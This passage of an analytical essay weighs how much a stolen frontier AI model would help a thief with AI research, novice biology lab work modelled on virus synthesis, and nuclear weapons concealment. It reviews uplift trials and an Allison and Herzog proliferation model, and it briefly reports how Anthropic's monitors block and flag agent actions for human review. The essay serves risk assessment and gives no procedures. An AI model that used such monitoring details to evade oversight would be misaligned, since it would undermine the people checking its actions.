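According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment about what to do next by comparing its choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that the test used moments just before a researcher made a wrong choice, so the researchers were bound to look worse than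 usual. Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown it could judge which problems matter most.

These results suggest that experienced supervisors are important for now. At Anthropic, people who have trained many models choose the projects and can notice when an agent is on the wrong track. A thief without such people would have the same model but often could not tell its good work from its bad.

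The thief would also need a way to catch agents' mistakes. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, and that its monitoring software had blocked about 0.002% of them, roughly 20,000, as dangerous. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers.

A shortage of chips would reduce the benefit further. Suppose that 60% of the time in a research project goes on work that a model can speed up, such as writing code, and 40% goes on waiting for training runs. If the project originally takes the developer one unit of time, the time it takes with help is

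time = 0.6 ÷ s + 0.4 × c

Here s is how many times faster the model makes the first kind of work, and c is how many times longer training runs take on fewer chips. The table uses invented figures, with s = 5.

| | Time without the model | Time with the model | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.9 times |
| Thief with a quarter of the chips | 2.20 | 1.72 | 1.3 times |

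The thief gains less from the model than the developer does, and is still slower with it than the developer was without it. A thief could run smaller experiments, and a good model might choose more informative ones. But running the model's agents also takes chips, which then can't be used for training.

Banerjee's argument therefore applies best to a country that already has a capable laboratory and plenty of chips, much as East German spying helped most in industries already close to the Western level. This could change quickly. The share of work that Claude led grew from under 1% to 26% in six months, and a model that could supervise itself would be far more useful to a thief without experts.

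### Beginners in a biology laboratory

AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so a model can do much of it directly. In laboratory work, a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Researchers have tested whether a model helps beginners do this by randomly giving some a language model and others only the internet. An early trial at Los Alamos divided ten employees between the internet alone and the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model, which was too few people for a firm conclusion.

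*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to complete five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

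Of the 153 people, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, initially including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks. The models ran without the usual safety filters, as a stolen copy could.

The main question was how many people would finish the three core tasks. The table compares the results with the researchers' planning assumptions and with a survey of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction).

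| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with models and five without them finished the core tasks, so the result is very uncertain. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

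Other results suggest that the models more likely gave a modest benefit than none. The group with models did better on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis of all the tasks together, and estimated from it that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

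More than half of the people with neither a mentor nor AI managed to grow cells within eight weeks. The researchers had expected this to be hard for beginners because people usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge the health of cells by eye, from a mentor. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and depends on muscle memory and sense memory. But the people who succeeded without a mentor must have built up whatever bodily skill the task takes by practising.

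Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos may have taught some of what a mentor would, because they can show hand movements that a written answer can only describe. This fits Revill and Jefferson's argument that information technology has partly eroded the barrier of tacit knowledge in biology.

### Wrong advice and missing skill

The models often gave the beginners wrong advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans from the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. The reanalysis focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right combination of supplied materials before doing any bench work. By the trial's original count, 56 people with models had chosen correctly but only 12 had completed the task, which suggested that most of them had failed at the practical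 part.

The laboratory notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Up to 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded at the practical part, compared with 12 of 56 (21%) on the original count. The 29 may have been more careful than the others, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. But some failures that looked like a lack of hand skill came from choosing the wrong materials, which better advice could have prevented.

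Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit.

There seem to be no published results from a laboratory trial of comparable size for the newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work. It found no statistically significant difference between how much Reflection's Beam model and Kimi K3 helped beginners, and Reflection concluded that neither model offers them material help. That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because comparing two models cannot show how much either helps beyond what beginners could do with the internet alone. Reflection says laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

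### Why written tests gave a different impression

Written tests had led many people to expect more. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3.

Beginners can also use models to score higher on such tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study done entirely on computers, access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the virology test, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The same sort of help made little measurable difference to the core tasks in the laboratory, though.

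Part of the explanation may be that experts write the questions. An expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already decided which details matter and described them in technical language. A beginner at the bench may not notice those details or recognize a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly notes that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

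Even the models of late 2026 do less well when a test leaves them to decide more of the next steps themselves. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five models the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The models usually interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show they had the relevant knowledge.

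This resembles what Collins called mismatched salience. An experienced biologist could supply the hint, but a thief who stole the model because they lacked biologists would have no one to provide it. The test may be somewhat harsh, since it graded models against what each laboratory had decided, and another choice might also have worked. However, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found a similar weakness in a test about laboratory procedures. Models did comparatively badly on questions that called for tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the best approach.

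METR warns against treating the laboratory trial as conclusive. It measures both a model's ability and the participants' ability to use it, and 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. A thief with years to practise might get more out of the same model. Developers also released four new leading models during the trial.

### The claim about nuclear weapons

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that in the worst case, leading models may rival entire weapon design teams within a few years, "especially in compressing tacit knowledge". In that case, a country could use a model to do some of the work of the skilled staff it lacks.

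They do not test this claim. They support it by citing other authors, including a philosophical article on what language models know, and by pointing to the models' rapid progress in science and engineering. That progress is real, but the models' skill at answering scientific questions also led forecasters to expect too much from the biology trial.

Most of the article concerns a mathematical model of a race between hiding nuclear programs and finding them. At time t, the advantage of a country trying to hide its program is

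advantage = P(t) − D(t)

P is the country's ability to evade detection, and D is the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect it. In the formula for P, g sets how fast new technology improves it:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The table separates what the authors assumed from what they took from evidence.

| Part of the model | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting levels | P = 20, D = 50 | Assumed, to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead |
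| Early growth of P | Doubles every 36, 25 or 7 months | Borrowed from trends in other technologies, computer chips and AI |
| Upper limit of P | 120 | Assumed, to stand for limits on materials and production |
| Secret weapons attempts | 0.05 a year | Assumed, then compared with programs discovered since 1991 |

Over ten years, the three growth rates give a 16%, 23% or 33% chance of at least one undetected attempt to build a weapon. With the fastest growth, the chance rises to 76% if countries also try more often once detection has fallen behind. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not evidence for them. Some measures of AI ability double every seven months, but nobody has shown that the ability to hide a weapons program therefore does too. Allison and Herzog call their index a heuristic rather than a prediction.

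The model also has no separate term for whether the country can make the weapon work. A government might hide a workshop for ten years and still fail to build a bomb in it, much as Libya worked undetected for years without a successful centrifuge program.

Allison and Herzog answer one objection, that governments have often struggled to absorb new technology. They argue that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it, and compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone operations. But those hobbyists had spent years flying real drones, so the comparison is a better argument for the value of practice than for the value of advice.

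### What advice leaves undone

Good advice could still save a lot of time by reducing the number of failed attempts. In Collins's sample note on the sapphire measurement, the first success took 17 months, but later ones needed only about seven runs, or three weeks at the same pace. A model that had learned everything the experimenters discovered might therefore save a newcomer more than a year, though the newcomer would still have to hang the crystal and wait for it to stop ringing.

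A stolen model can only work with what its user reports. A laser builder might describe the circuit correctly but never mention the length of the capacitor lead. A photograph would help, and a good model might prompt the user for one, but some faults can only be found by measurement. When the cause of a failure is unknown, as with Fogbank's missing impurity, chemists may get likely explanations from a model, but they still have to make new batches to find out which is right. A thief would have to run tests on real equipment, without the experienced designers who supplied test results to the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment.

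A model might extract some unwritten knowledge from stolen records. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) found that strong models could write down tacit knowledge from examples of experts' behaviour, such as conversations, and that this improved later answers more than the experts' own explanations did. A weaker model gained nothing from the same material. A thief who had a developer's internal messages as well as its weights could try to recover the training staff's working habits this way. The method should work less well for the feel of a tool or the right amount of grease, which people rarely describe in conversation.

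A stolen model can give advice, but it cannot supply materials. The biology trial began with a stocked laboratory, so it probably understates the difficulty a beginner starting from nothing would face. A model might help design a centrifuge, but a nuclear program would still have to make thousands of them and run them long enough to enrich the uranium.

Experienced scientists face the same limit. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

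Machines could take over more of the practical work, as they did for the polymerase chain reaction. A model connected to automated laboratory equipment could run an experiment, read the result and adjust the next one without relying on a beginner to do the work or describe the outcome. The thief would have less to learn about the procedures but would need to buy the equipment and keep it working.
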